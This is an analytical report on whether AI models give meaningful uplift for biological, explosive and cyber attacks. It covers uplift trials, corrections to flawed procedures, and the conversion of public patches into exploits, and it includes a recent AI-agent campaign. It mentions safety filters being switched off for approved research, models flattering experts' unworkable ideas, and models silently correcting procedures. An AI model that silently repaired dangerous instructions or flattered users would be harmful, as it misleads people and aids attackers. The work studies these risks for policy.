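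Each of the twelve biologists had an hour. Ten used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and web search, and two used web search alone. Esvelt scored the answers out of 100 against the report's findings, using copies of the same Claude model as graders. The Claude users averaged 28.5 and the other two 43.5, while a 2010 magazine article on a related subject scored 36. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and with only two people in one group, we can conclude very little from it. But Claude clearly didn't lead these biologists to the danger. It often told them, wrongly, that the bacteria wouldn't be able to feed themselves, and most of them seem to have believed it.

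Esvelt, who already knew the answer, then questioned Claude himself while trying not to hint at it. In fifteen minutes he got a summary that scored 80.2. The smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku scored only 5 with the same kind of guidance.

So the model could produce most of the right reasoning, but only for someone who knew there was something to find. Esvelt thinks he did better partly because he avoided irrelevant tangents and kept asking the model to give examples and reconsider its answers. The biologists had no reason to persist after reading its answer that the bacteria would starve. If that explanation is right, a public warning could increase the uplift the same model gives its users, because they would know that a reassuring first answer was probably wrong. Esvelt's result can't establish this, since he knew far more than a warning would convey and may have unintentionally given the model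 hints.

It also gives a reason to be cautious about transcripts from experts, including his own, because a specialist who recognises a promising answer and pursues it may get much more from a model than someone who doesn't know the subject.

Esvelt suggests that models may first help only experts who already know of a threat, then experts who don't, and finally people with no training. Relman's account seems to fit the middle stage, although his pathogen was well known and nobody has reported testing the plan. The experiment used a Claude model from October 2024, which is far weaker than the models of late 2026, so its poor performance is no evidence that current models would fail.

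### Listing the most dangerous parts of a document

The simplest request of this kind is for a list. Suppose an inspector publishes a 400-page safety review of a factory, describing 200 weaknesses in no particular order. Four are serious, but only a specialist could tell which. A user pastes in the review and asks which parts are the most dangerous.

An intruder without that expertise has time to study ten weaknesses. His chance of including at least one of the serious four is about 19% if he picks at random, and 100% if the model gives him a correct list of the four. The model has made him about five times as likely to study a serious weakness, even though every word of the review was already public. A specialist who can spot the four while skimming only saves some time.

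Leaving out the working detail made a summary of the hydrogen bomb article safer, but it doesn't help here. The user has the whole review, so the model could answer with only four page numbers. Those numbers contain no dangerous information by themselves, so a rule against dangerous details in the output wouldn't cover them. OpenAI's exception for supplied text allows classification, so it would probably permit this answer.

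The factory's engineers need the same list. If they can afford ten repairs and choose at random, their chance of fixing all four serious weaknesses is about 1 in 300,000. With the list, it is 100%. They gain more from the list than the intruder does, because they have to find every serious weakness and he needs only one. The list also becomes useless to him once they have made the repairs.

This favours highlighting a danger where defenders can act on it first. The case is weaker where they can't, for instance because repairs would take ten years, or because the danger lies in an organism's biology and can't be repaired. Even then a warning can be worthwhile, because scientists can't avoid a dangerous line of research if they don't know it is dangerous. The report on mirror bacteria, for example, was published although nobody had made such an organism.

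Petro also argues for openness more broadly, because discoveries in the life sciences build on one another across many fields and general restrictions could hold back vaccines and treatments in ways that are hard to foresee. He describes a 1982 panel of the US National Academy of Sciences, which proposed restricting university research only if it met four conditions. One was that no uncontrolled source outside the United States could supply the information. Under that condition, drawing attention to a published idea would never justify a restriction. But the panel was thinking about the Soviet Union, which had plenty of scientists to search the literature, so its reasoning applies less well to a small group that has never thought of looking.

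A wrong list has mixed effects. If the model picks ten weaknesses and none is serious, the intruder wastes time, but the engineers may repair those ten and believe the factory is safe.

Refusing can also draw attention to a danger. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary may infer from the concealment that the idea is valuable. If a model summarises nineteen chapters of a book and declines the twentieth, the reader knows which chapter to study. When The New York Times asked Claude about a microbe that threatens crops, Claude refused and suggested continuing with an older model, which then discussed the microbe in detail. Anthropic said that it offers older models deliberately, because they are less likely to provide harmful information. But the user had already learned from the refusal that the company worried about this microbe. A model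 could avoid giving such clues by declining to rank the dangers in any document, but then the factory's engineers would have to work through all 400 pages themselves.

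## Correcting flawed procedures

Someone who has found a dangerous document, understood it and picked out the relevant part can still fail because the document is wrong. Its author may have miscopied a figure, left out a step or never tried the procedure. A faithful translation or summary preserves the mistake, but a correction gives the reader something the document did not contain. How much uplift a correction provides depends on how often errors stop people now and whether a reader who couldn't find the error can use the fix.

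### Errors in terrorist manuals

In the 2000s, some writers on terrorism described the internet as a university for self-taught attackers. Anne Stenersen (2008), in *The Internet*, examined the training material on jihadist websites and found plenty of it. The best-known collection held about 300 Arabic documents, or some 10,000 pages. Almost everything came from open sources, including US Army manuals, so in theory it was very easy to obtain.

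People without any relevant experience compiled manuals from other websites and could not tell whether the information was correct, so some of it was misleading or "totally wrong". Stenersen thought this was typical of manuals on biological and nuclear weapons. Other forum members often knew no more than the compiler, so they did not point out many technical flaws, and they tended to praise any training material. The amount of material also made it hard for beginners to tell good manuals from bad ones.

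Abu Mus'ab al-Suri, an al-Qaeda strategist and one of the movement's keenest promoters of home study, recommended learning the basics from online manuals but insisted that an experienced chemist supervise any manufacture of explosives.

Michael Kenney, who spent five months interviewing militants and officials in Britain and Spain, considered lack of practice a bigger problem than bad instructions. In *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (National Institute of Justice, 2010), he contrasts the doctors behind the failed car bombings in London and Glasgow in 2007 with the petty criminals who killed more than 50 people in London in 2005. The doctors were far better educated but worse at making bombs than the earlier group, two of whom had trained in Pakistan. In *Beyond the Internet* (2010), Kenney concludes that the internet spreads technical instructions well but practical experience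 badly.

It is hard to say how many plots have failed because of a wrong instruction, since when a bomb doesn't go off, it is seldom clear whether the manual or the maker was at fault. The barrier has also been getting lower without AI. COJIT's *Improved terrorist practical learning potentials from internet-based platforms* reports that online training material became more effective for teaching over about ten years, which helped lone attackers in particular. Stenersen, in *‘Bomb-making for Beginners’*, describes online bomb-making courses offered by al-Qaeda sympathisers. Few people took an active part but many showed interest, which she took as a sign of demand for more than a manual.

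### The Justice Department's report of 1997

After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, Congress asked the attorney general how easily the public could get instructions for making bombs. The US Department of Justice (1997) reported that anyone could get them. The Library of Congress held at least 50 publications substantially devoted to the subject, and a single website listed more than 110 texts.

Criminals evidently read these manuals. Between 1985 and June 1996, investigators of at least 30 bombings and four attempted bombings recovered instructions that the suspects had taken from the internet. The department acknowledged that owning a manual is only circumstantial evidence of having used it. Bombing incidents increased almost fourfold between 1984 and 1994, but the department had no data on how much of the rise, if any, was due to published instructions.

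These figures are evidence against relying on errors as a barrier, at least for ordinary explosives, because some of the manuals in circulation were apparently good enough for some readers. By contrast, the department knew of no working nuclear device built from published information, although it knew of about 117 nuclear threats since 1970, roughly half of which came with sketches or phrases taken from public sources. The lack of a working device is weak evidence about the accuracy of the texts, because nuclear material is so hard to get.

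Errors can also hurt the reader. One member of an online discussion group complained in 1996 that he had nearly lost his arms following a posted recipe. The same month, two boys aged 11 and 14 suffered bad burns in Massachusetts while trying to follow instructions from the internet. It is unclear whether the instructions were wrong or the boys misapplied them. But a faulty procedure may protect the public by injuring whoever tries it, and sometimes that is a curious child.

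Because the information was widely available and the First Amendment protects most publication of it, the department focused on the intentions of the person spreading it. It supported a law against distributing such instructions with the intent that someone use them for a crime, or knowing that a particular recipient plans to. Congress eventually passed such a law, with a maximum sentence of 20 years (Congressional Research Service, *Bomb-Making Online*, 2003).

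That law treats copying and correcting alike. A person may be guilty if they hand over a useless manual hoping it will kill people, but is not guilty for publishing an accurate one for engineers. This is a reasonable way to assign blame, but like the coordination test in Mehanna's case, it does not depend on uplift.

The report contains an example where the difference matters. A few hours after the Oklahoma City bombing, someone posted directions for building a similar bomb. Another posting explained how the bomber could have improved the device. The department cited both to show how available the information was, but the second posting, if correct, added something that even the bomber apparently did not know.

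### Correct instructions and tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge limits what any correction can achieve. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists for her book *Barriers to Bioweapons*. Her later article, *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, describes what happened when a Soviet institute sent a biological weapon it had designed to another site for production.

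The production staff were professionals with extensive written protocols and samples, but they could not make the weapon until a team from the institute came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the new site then took three more years of experiments, and the result differed from the original. It took five years to achieve production.

The protocols came from the people who knew the weapon best, so correcting misprints would not have solved the problem. The writers had left out things they did without noticing, and some of the institute's knowledge was held by the team as a whole rather than by any one member. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also points out that even a procedure that worked in the original laboratory needs adjusting wherever equipment, supplies and staff differ.

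In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) think that safety assessments rely too much on tacit knowledge. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses and built an explosive, and they argue that language models can put into words much of what makes such projects succeed. His success shows that a determined person can do it, but not how many others tried and failed, or whether the same approach would work with living organisms, which are less predictable than chemicals. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in her book that this unpredictability makes specialised knowledge more important.

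The three researchers may also mean different things by "tacit". Some practical knowledge is tacit only because nobody wrote it down, and a model trained on many scientists' descriptions of their failures may well be able to supply it. Other skills can't be put into words. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that the first kind exists but thinks it is a small part of tacit knowledge. If she is right, a model can replace some of what the visiting Soviet scientists said, but not what their colleagues learned by working next to them.

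Kenney's research suggests one way even this partial help could matter. Attackers need practice, but practising exposes them to neighbours and the police, so some groups let members try a weapon only on the last day of training. If a model's corrections spare attackers several failed attempts, the attackers also have fewer chances of being caught. Kenney would stress that they still need practice, however accurate the recipe.

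### How correction differs from translation

A bilingual person who knows no chemistry can translate a chemical procedure perfectly, including its misprints. Correcting the procedure requires knowing how it ought to work, and the corrector has to supply that knowledge because the document doesn't contain it. The argument that the user already has the material therefore doesn't hold for corrections. OpenAI's exception for supplied text reflects this by forbidding models to correct instructions intended for harm.

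Correcting an error can be meaningful uplift even when the right figure is already in a textbook, as it often is. A reader who doesn't suspect an error has no reason to check the textbook, and one who finds two sources that disagree may not know which to trust. Stenersen's beginners had this problem even with 10,000 pages available to them.

A correction can be very valuable because one serious error may make a procedure worthless. In the invented five-step chain used earlier, perfect correction raised the chance of success more than perfect help with any other informational step, though no model corrects perfectly.

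### GPT-5 and the cloning protocol

The best-documented case of a model improving a laboratory procedure is a harmless one. In OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), GPT-5 worked on a standard method of cloning DNA, in which scientists join pieces of DNA into a ring and put the ring into bacteria, which copy it. OpenAI and Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, found that GPT-5's changes yielded 79 times as many bacterial colonies with the correct DNA as the standard protocol did from the same amount of starting material.

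GPT-5 proposed variants of the procedure, which scientists tested in the laboratory. For the joining step, it suggested eight to ten variants in each of five rounds, 44 in all. The scientists carried them out, counted the colonies and gave the best results back to the model, using fixed prompts and adding no ideas of their own. For the other step, getting the DNA into the bacteria, GPT-5 proposed 13 variants in a single round. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) describes the same division of labour.

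Most of the gain came from one simple change, which was to concentrate the bacteria before adding the DNA. Scientists generally avoid this because the cells are fragile, though OpenAI acknowledges that others had published a similar idea. It was the best new way of getting DNA into the bacteria and raised the yield 36-fold, while the best new joining method raised it only 2.6-fold. If the two effects had multiplied exactly, the total gain would have been about 94-fold.

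The smaller improvement is more interesting here. GPT-5 added two proteins that biologists already knew well, but OpenAI could find no laboratory method that had made them work together. Each protein alone made the result worse than the standard protocol, but together they improved it. Someone who had read about each protein separately would not have found this method in the published literature, and it wasn't in the protocol that GPT-5 started from.

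The experiment provides limited evidence about correcting flawed procedures, for two reasons. The standard protocol already worked, so GPT-5 was improving it rather than repairing it. GPT-5 also needed a competent laboratory to test which of its ideas were good. The scientists first measured each variant only once, and when they retested the eight best joining methods, many did less well. Someone with the same 44 suggestions and no laboratory would have had little idea which to use. OpenAI does not expect most scientists to adopt even the best-performing method, because the standard one is simpler and more robust.

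The researchers also gave two of the protocols to a robot, which provided a rare measurement of how much manual skill matters. An early GPT-5 protocol improved the robot's results about as much as people's, 2.13-fold against 2.39-fold. But the robot produced only about a tenth as many colonies as people did with the same instructions, so poor execution lowered the yield far more than the better protocol raised it. OpenAI suggests that the causes included imprecise handling of liquids, temperature control and the nuances of how people handle cells.

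GPT-5's later work with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks had comparable limits. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab*, the published improvements came from making a single protein, and when the researchers tried twelve others, they could detect only six. People still had to oversee the protocols. One unit-conversion error in the code led to a plate that produced no protein.

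### Scores on troubleshooting tests

Repairing a procedure usually means working out why an attempt failed. The Virology Capabilities Test measures this skill with 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories, some with images, and avoids openly hazardous material. According to a post published by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 model did better in early 2025 than 94% of expert virologists on questions from their own specialities.

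That result is now out of date. In April 2026 SecureBio, the non-profit that developed the test, ran it on a pre-release version of GPT-5.5. The model scored 52.0%, higher than every expert who had taken the test. A later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored about 54%, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. On a separate test of help with real laboratory protocols, OpenAI reported 63.2% for GPT-Rosalind, its life sciences model, and 55.8% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI had kept that test's data private, so the models could not have memorised the answers.

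Outsiders can't always tell how companies obtained such scores. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked published reports against a list of details readers need to judge a test. OpenAI's report on o3 fully or partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to its test of protocol questions.

A model can also outrank experts and still often be wrong. *Bio hazards* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 beat all the specialists but got nearly half the questions wrong, because the questions are so hard that the experts averaged only 22%. Most real errors in a procedure are probably easier to spot than those tested, but even the most knowledgeable adviser available may still often be wrong.

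### Why a novice may not benefit

The test gives a model a clear description of a problem, written by someone who knew which details mattered. A novice has to notice those details first, and may report only that "it didn't work", leaving out the observation that would explain why. The novice then has to decide whether to believe the model's answer before doing what it recommends.

*Bio hazards* reports that novices who took the virology test with help from AI scored 28%, while recent models working alone scored between 55% and 61%. The comparison isn't exact, since the novices may have used weaker models, but it suggests that people can miss much of the information a model can provide even before they enter a laboratory. In a 2025 laboratory trial that METR's post describes, AI made no significant difference to whether novices completed the core tasks.

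Ben Ouagrham-Gormley points out that a person who needs the model's help can't tell when the help is bad. Suppose, for example, that a harmless procedure has twenty steps, two of them wrong. A model finds and correctly fixes each wrong step 90% of the time, but it also introduces an error into each correct step 10% of the time. On average it makes 3.6 changes, half of which introduce errors.

A specialist who can recognise and reject the bad changes gets a fully correct procedure 81% of the time (0.9²), while a novice who accepts every change gets one only about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). The novice is still better off than with the original, which could never have worked. The specialist may not have needed the model, since anyone who can recognise a bad change can probably find some errors unaided. The people who gain most are those who can recognise a good correction but would not have thought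 of it themselves.

A novice who can try the procedure and report back may do better than 12%, because the model can revise its advice after each failure, as GPT-5 did. But GPT-5 got careful colony counts from trained scientists. A novice might report a failure caused by their own clumsiness, and the model might then change a step that was correct.

Even experts don't get reliable corrections yet. *Bio hazards* reports that Anthropic's Mythos and Opus models helped biologists with doctorates write better virology protocols than colleagues who had only the internet, and write them much faster. Every protocol still contained a critical error. When an expert proposed an unworkable idea, the models also tended to encourage the expert rather than correct the mistake.

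### Corrections that nobody requested

A user who asks only for a legible copy of a document may also receive corrections to it. Around 2002, a group calling itself Supporters of Jihad retyped part of a long paramilitary manual from the 1980s war in Afghanistan because repeated copying had made the scans hard to read. Stenersen reports that the group kept the original text but corrected some mistakes and added pictures. She doesn't specify whether the mistakes were in spelling or in substance.

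A language model asked to tidy a procedure into numbered steps could easily do the same. Models generate likely text, and for a common procedure the usual figure is more likely than a misprint. Developers also train them to be helpful, and most people who ask for a tidier document would be glad to have its mistakes fixed. It is unclear how often current models silently correct technical procedures.

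Such a correction would be hard to detect. The request mentions only formatting, so a filter for requests to repair dangerous instructions would miss it, and the model might not indicate that it had changed anything. Developers also can't rely on what a model says about its own output. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 sometimes declined a task and then, in the same answer, listed options that included the correct one.

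Comparing the output with the input would work better. Simple software can flag a changed number, though it would be less reliable with converted units or a missing step that the model has filled in. Developers could also measure the problem safely by planting errors in bread recipes or routine laboratory methods, asking a model to reformat the text, and counting how many errors remain and how many new ones appear.

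The best response to a suspected mistake in an ordinary document is to point it out and leave the text unchanged. A lawyer may need a contract exactly as the parties signed it, and a nurse should know that a dose looked wrong before anyone changes it. With a dangerous procedure, though, pointing out the mistake provides most of the help that correcting it would, because a reader who knows which step is wrong can look up that step.

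A model that follows OpenAI's exception should therefore reproduce the error without pointing it out. That avoids uplift, but it is uncomfortable when the error could injure whoever tries the procedure, including someone like the two boys in Massachusetts. The model can still warn the user that attempting the procedure could kill them, without saying where the error is.

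## Turning published software flaws into working attacks

When someone finds a security flaw in a widely used program, they usually tell its maker first. The maker writes a patch, a change to the code that removes the flaw, and a public notice follows. Most notices include an identifier from the shared catalogue CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) and a short description of the flaw and the versions it affects. Anyone can read the notice and download the patch, because everyone who runs the program needs to update it.

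To attack a system that still runs the old version, a person needs an exploit, which is an input or program that uses the flaw to do something the system should prevent, such as running the attacker's own code. Notices seldom include one. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) explains that notices are mainly meant to alert administrators, and that researchers often keep exploit code confidential for ethical reasons. It cites an earlier project in which 43 experts spent more than 3,600 hours reproducing 368 Linux flaws, about ten hours per flaw. A model that does this work starts from entirely public material, but the exploit it produces may not be public.

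### What a patch gives away

Attackers have long compared programs with their patched versions to learn what the patch fixed. In 2008, Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues automated part of this work in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*. A patch often adds a check that rejects unsafe input, which reveals where the flaw is and roughly what input triggers it. Their software used these checks to produce exploits for five Microsoft programs, usually within minutes and once in under 30 seconds. As far as they knew, some of these flaws had no previously published exploit.

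Brumley and colleagues used "exploit" broadly, for any input that made the old version break a chosen safety rule, even if it only crashed the program. The security blog Errata Security objected in *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008) that this was not a "working exploit", because turning a patch into a real attack took many steps and the software automated one of them, in certain cases. The objection was correct, but Brumley and colleagues had a reason to advise caution and assume that anyone with a patch also has an exploit. At the time, 80% of computers using Windows Update took about 24 hours to check for a new patch, so the first people to receive one could have attacked computers that didn't have it yet.

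Brumley later helped build a test around the distinction Errata Security had drawn. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides the route from a patch to full control into 16 capabilities. The lowest is reaching the faulty code, crashing the program is slightly higher, and running code of the attacker's choice is at the top. Lee and Brumley criticise earlier tests of AI models for counting a crash as success.

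### GPT-4 with and without the description

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early test of a language model on this task, though it is now mainly of historical interest. It tested GPT-4, connected to a web browser, a terminal and a search engine, on 15 known flaws in websites, Python packages and other open-source software. GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 (87%) when given the public description of each flaw, but only one (7%) without the descriptions. Nine other models and two standard scanning programs exploited none, even though those that could use the descriptions had them.

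The 87% figure is the share of flaws the model exploited in at least one of five attempts. Single attempts succeeded 40% of the time. One of the two flaws it never exploited had a detailed description in Chinese, which the paper suggests may have confused the model.

The model, tools and flaws stayed the same, so the comparison isolates how much the description helped GPT-4. The description helped it exploit flaws as well as find them. Without descriptions, GPT-4 still identified the right flaw in five cases, a third of the total, but could exploit only one of those five.

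The comparison does not show how much the model helps someone who already has the description, which is what the already-available argument is about. Measuring that would take one group of people with the description and ordinary tools, and another group who also had GPT-4. Fang and colleagues had neither group, and the scanners are a poor substitute for the first because they can't develop exploits by themselves.

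The paper does include a rough guess that an expert would need half an hour per flaw at $50 an hour, or $25. GPT-4 cost $3.52 per attempt, which comes to $8.80 per success. It would save that expert about $16 and some time, which is little uplift. For somebody with no security training, the baseline might be close to zero, and an agent that succeeds in 40% of its attempts would then account for nearly all of that person's ability, so the 87% figure is compatible with both little uplift and a great deal of it.

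The 80-point gap from descriptions is also specific to GPT-4, because a more capable model needs less of a hint. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose AI agents could find an exploit "just by knowing roughly what it was about", well before the public patch.

### Success rates and prices

Ullah and colleagues built CVE-GENIE, a system in which several AI agents read a notice about a flaw, rebuild the vulnerable software, write an exploit and check one another's work. It reproduced 428 of 841 flaws published between June 2024 and May 2025, at an average of $2.77 per flaw. If that average includes the failures, each success cost about $5.40. There was no public demonstration to copy for 231 of the successes. A developer could hardly describe those exploits as publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form", which is the test in California's SB 53.

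The researchers also gave the system less information about 15 flaws that it could reliably reproduce with all of it. The system still reproduced 11 without the security advisories, 10 without the patch and 9 with only the short description. Reproducing one flaw took two runs, 20 minutes and $4.50 from the description alone, but 9 minutes and $0.67 when the system also had the patch.

CVE-GENIE's success rate is limited evidence about attacks, because "reproducing" a flaw can mean only crashing a program, as in the paper's main example. Much of the success also came from how the researchers organised the agents, since OpenAI's o3 model, working as a single agent with the same tools, reproduced none of the 15 flaws. But the researchers have published the system, so other people don't have to repeat that work.

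Harder targets cost more to attack. Lee and Brumley tested nine models on 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. They gave the models the patch for each flaw and left V8's normal defences on. All nine models reached the faulty code on nearly every flaw, but only Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public, regularly reached the top of the ladder, doing so on 18 flaws. GPT-5.5 did so once, using OpenAI's own agent software. Mythos Preview had three runs at each flaw, at an average of $204 per run, so each success cost about $1,400 once failed attempts are included. Google pays $10,000 for the first working exploit of each of these flaws, which gives some idea of what the work is worth when people do it.

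In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) gave models an input that already triggered each flaw. With standard defences off, Mythos Preview exploited 157 of 898 flaws and GPT-5.5 exploited 120. When the researchers reran the successful cases with the defences on, Mythos Preview succeeded in 45 and GPT-5.5 in 21.

Anthropic then ran the closest modern equivalent of the 2008 experiment. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave Mythos Preview 18 patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine and 21 for the core of Windows, whose source code is secret. The model produced eight working exploits from each set. The first Firefox exploit took just under an hour. The eight Windows exploits, each of which gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, cost $15,700 in total.

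| Test | Public material supplied | Flaws exploited | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, GPT-4 | Description | 13 of 15 | $8.80 per success |
| Ullah and colleagues, CVE-GENIE | Notice, with patch and advisories where available | 428 of 841 | $2.77 per flaw |
| Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 | Description and triggering input | 120 of 898 | $260 per success |
| Lee and Brumley, Mythos Preview | Description and patch | 18 of 41 | $1,400 per success |
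| Xiao and colleagues, Mythos Preview on Windows | Patch and advisory | 8 of 21 | $2,000 per success |

The later tests used much harder targets and stricter definitions of success, so the rows do not show prices rising over time. The costs cover the models' computing but not the work of the specialists who prepared the tests. Xiao and colleagues conclude that a lone operator could now turn a month's patches into exploits in an afternoon with "no specialized expertise". That may be true, but no untrained person took part. The 2026 figures come from models from that spring and are probably too low for the models of late 2026.

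A model writing an exploit can test it against a copy of the program and try again until the budget runs out, whereas GPT-5 needed scientists to test its suggestions in the cloning experiment. Writing an exploit also requires no manual skill, and a mistake wastes only a few minutes.

### From exploits to attacks

Xiao and colleagues point out that attackers who have a working exploit still have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection to carry out a campaign. The Windows exploits in their study only help someone who can already run programs on the machine, and the researchers tested Firefox's engine separately from the rest of the browser.

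But models can do some of these later steps too. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), a newsletter article from the investment firm a16z, describes a campaign that began on 31 August 2026. One operator used a few hundred AI agents to attack print-management software with two flaws that had become public four days earlier. The agents wrote exploits, took a list of targets from an internet scanning service, and broke into the first victim in under four hours. The security company GreyNoise counted 395 compromised organisations, half of them schools, in 48 countries.

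*Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits* (Faisal, 2026) reports a similar discovery. Google's researchers found a program on an attacker's server. It monitored popular web applications for security updates, identified what each one fixed, wrote an exploit and launched it without human involvement.

The August campaign complicates the case for refusing such requests. In *ExploitGym*, OpenAI's normal safety filters stopped all of GPT-5.5's attempts, 88% of them before the model had used a tool. (The researchers got their main results through programmes that switch the filters off for approved security work.) But the August operator used a cheap open-weight model, which no company's filter could have stopped. Filters on the best closed models therefore mainly protect hard targets, such as browsers and operating systems, and only until open models can exploit them.

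### The time left to install a patch

Organisations rarely install a patch on the day it appears. They test it first, wait for a maintenance window or forget to install it. This delay was often tolerable because attackers were slow too. According to Xiao and colleagues, the WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft's patch, and a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant found that 16 of 25 flaws took attackers a month or more to exploit.

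Suppose attackers need 20 days to build an exploit. An organisation that patches in 11 days is never exposed to it, and one that takes 60 days is exposed for 40. If the exploit takes half a day instead, the first is exposed for 10.5 days and the second for 59.5. The second organisation was already exposed, but the first has lost the full protection that reasonably prompt patching gave it.

Installing a patch within 11 days is close to good practice. Xiao and colleagues' example of fast patching is Microsoft's automatic service for companies, which typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90% of an organisation's devices and forces a restart on day 11. Firefox updates itself, but its source code is public, so attackers can see a fix before users receive it. For the patches in Anthropic's test, the median time between the public fix and the release was 19 days. Many companies take weeks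 or months to patch, and medical devices and industrial control systems can take even longer.

The most quoted statistic on attackers' speed, the mean time to exploit a flaw, doesn't isolate how quickly they turn published flaws into attacks. Help Net Security reports in *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* that Google measured the mean at 63 days in 2018 and −1 day in 2024, and estimated it at −7 days in 2025. The recent figures are negative because they include attacks that began before a patch existed. If attackers use one flaw 34 days before its patch and another 20 days after, the mean is −7 days, even though nobody turned a patch into an attack quickly. A fall in the mean can come from more attacks on secret flaws, faster attacks on public ones, or both.

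The security company Rapid7 found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its appearance on the US government's list of exploited flaws fell from 8.5 days in 2024 to 5.0 in 2025. The list records when officials confirmed an attack, which may be well after it began. Rapid7 also found that the number of newly published serious flaws with confirmed attacks rose from 71 to 146 over the same period. Neither change shows how much AI contributed.

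Those 146 were still only 0.8% of the serious flaws published. Attackers ignore most flaws, presumably in part because an expert's time is better spent on the most promising few. If an exploit costs a few dollars, or even $2,000, that reason weakens, and more of the ignored flaws become worth trying. Microsoft's ratings of how likely a flaw is to be exploited are based on human attackers, so they may already be out of date. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws in Anthropic's test as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14, though it used only one of the "unlikely" ones to gain full control.

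### What defenders do with exploits

Defenders want exploits for nearly the same reason. Ullah and colleagues count more than 40,000 new flaws in 2025, and no organisation can fix everything at once. A working exploit proves that a flaw is dangerous, and Brumley and colleagues suggested in 2008 that their method could help software makers decide which bugs to fix first. Epoch AI, a research group, notes in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* (2026) that Mythos Preview helped Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks see which minor bugs mattered by combining several into a serious exploit. Exploits also let researchers check that a patch works and that detection software flags an attack.

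This is a strong argument against a blanket refusal, but an exploit helps defenders less than it helps the attacker, since defenders still have to install the patch. In the earlier factory example, a list of serious weaknesses favoured the engineers because they could make the repairs first. With software, the maker has often finished the repair before the notice appears, so the advantage depends on whether defenders install the patch before attackers have a working exploit.

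A company that ranks flaws by whether a model can exploit them could postpone a patch it needs. In *ExploitGym*, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often gave up early after deciding that a flaw was not exploitable. Some flaws in the test may really have been harmless, but when such a verdict is wrong, an attacker with a better model could exploit the flaw before the company patches it.

### The full-disclosure debate

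Security researchers argued about publishing exploits long before language models existed. According to Errata Security, people who discovered flaws used to publish everything, often including a demonstration, which angered users who were attacked before they could patch. Supporters of full disclosure replied that publishing flaws forced companies to fix their products and let administrators test their own systems.

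As a compromise, researchers today usually tell the maker about a flaw privately, and the public gets the patch and the notice while the exploit often stays secret. Keeping it secret assumes that building an exploit from a patch takes skills few people have. As that becomes less true, secrecy protects fewer people, although it still helps against attackers who lack a capable model. Administrators also need a published exploit less if they can produce their own.

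Vaguer notices would not restore the old protection, because the patch would still reveal the flaw, and they would make it harder for administrators to judge which updates were urgent. It is also hard to keep a flaw quiet until its patch is ready. Open-source projects often do so by sharing the details with a small group under embargo. Simon Willison, a programmer whom Schneier quotes, thinks they need new procedures if attackers can turn a rumour into an exploit so quickly.

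The remaining option is faster patching. Mozilla, for example, has moved Firefox's minor updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule. But a hospital can't speed up updates for a scanner whose manufacturer controls its software.

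## Trials that compare AI users with internet-only users

None of the tests of AI-written exploits compared people who had a model with people who had only a search engine and the same public material. Biology researchers have made that comparison several times. They set a task and let one group use an AI model and the internet, while a control group uses only the internet.

These trials test the already-available argument, that people could have done about as well without the model, more directly than any other kind of evidence. The control group tries to do the task without the model, so its success rate reflects how available the content is in practice, not just in theory. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in skill and patience, so a large difference between their results probably comes from the model. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source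 of biorisk?* (2025) gives much the same reason for the design, calling the internet "the most easily accessible alternative" to AI.

A tie between the groups, though, could mean either that the internet was enough for everyone, as the argument holds, or that everyone got stuck on something neither the internet nor the model could help with. Uplift is close to zero in both cases, but in the second a better model might raise it.

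### Trials that ended in a written plan

In the first trials, people worked out on paper how they would carry out a biological attack. Mouton, Lucas and Guest of the RAND Corporation reported in 2024 that plans written with language models were not significantly better than those written with the internet alone. OpenAI ran a similar trial of GPT-4 the same year, with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. On a ten-point scale, the model raised accuracy by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, and neither gain was statistically significant. Both trials used models that are now obsolete.

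By 2025 the results had changed. Anthropic describes trials in which people had up to two days to plan how they would acquire a biological weapon. Those who used Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored much higher than the internet-only group and made far fewer mistakes that would have ruined the plan. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that the groups had only 8 to 10 people, and lists no such trial for the other six companies it reviewed.

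Peppin, Reuel and colleagues argued in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) that many studies in this field were speculative or had weak and poorly documented methods, and that the evidence did not show an immediate risk from the language models of the time. Larger trials have since addressed part of that criticism. The complaint about documentation still applies to trials run by companies, which publish scores but not the plans being scored. Withholding the plans is sensible for security, but it means outsiders have to trust the graders.

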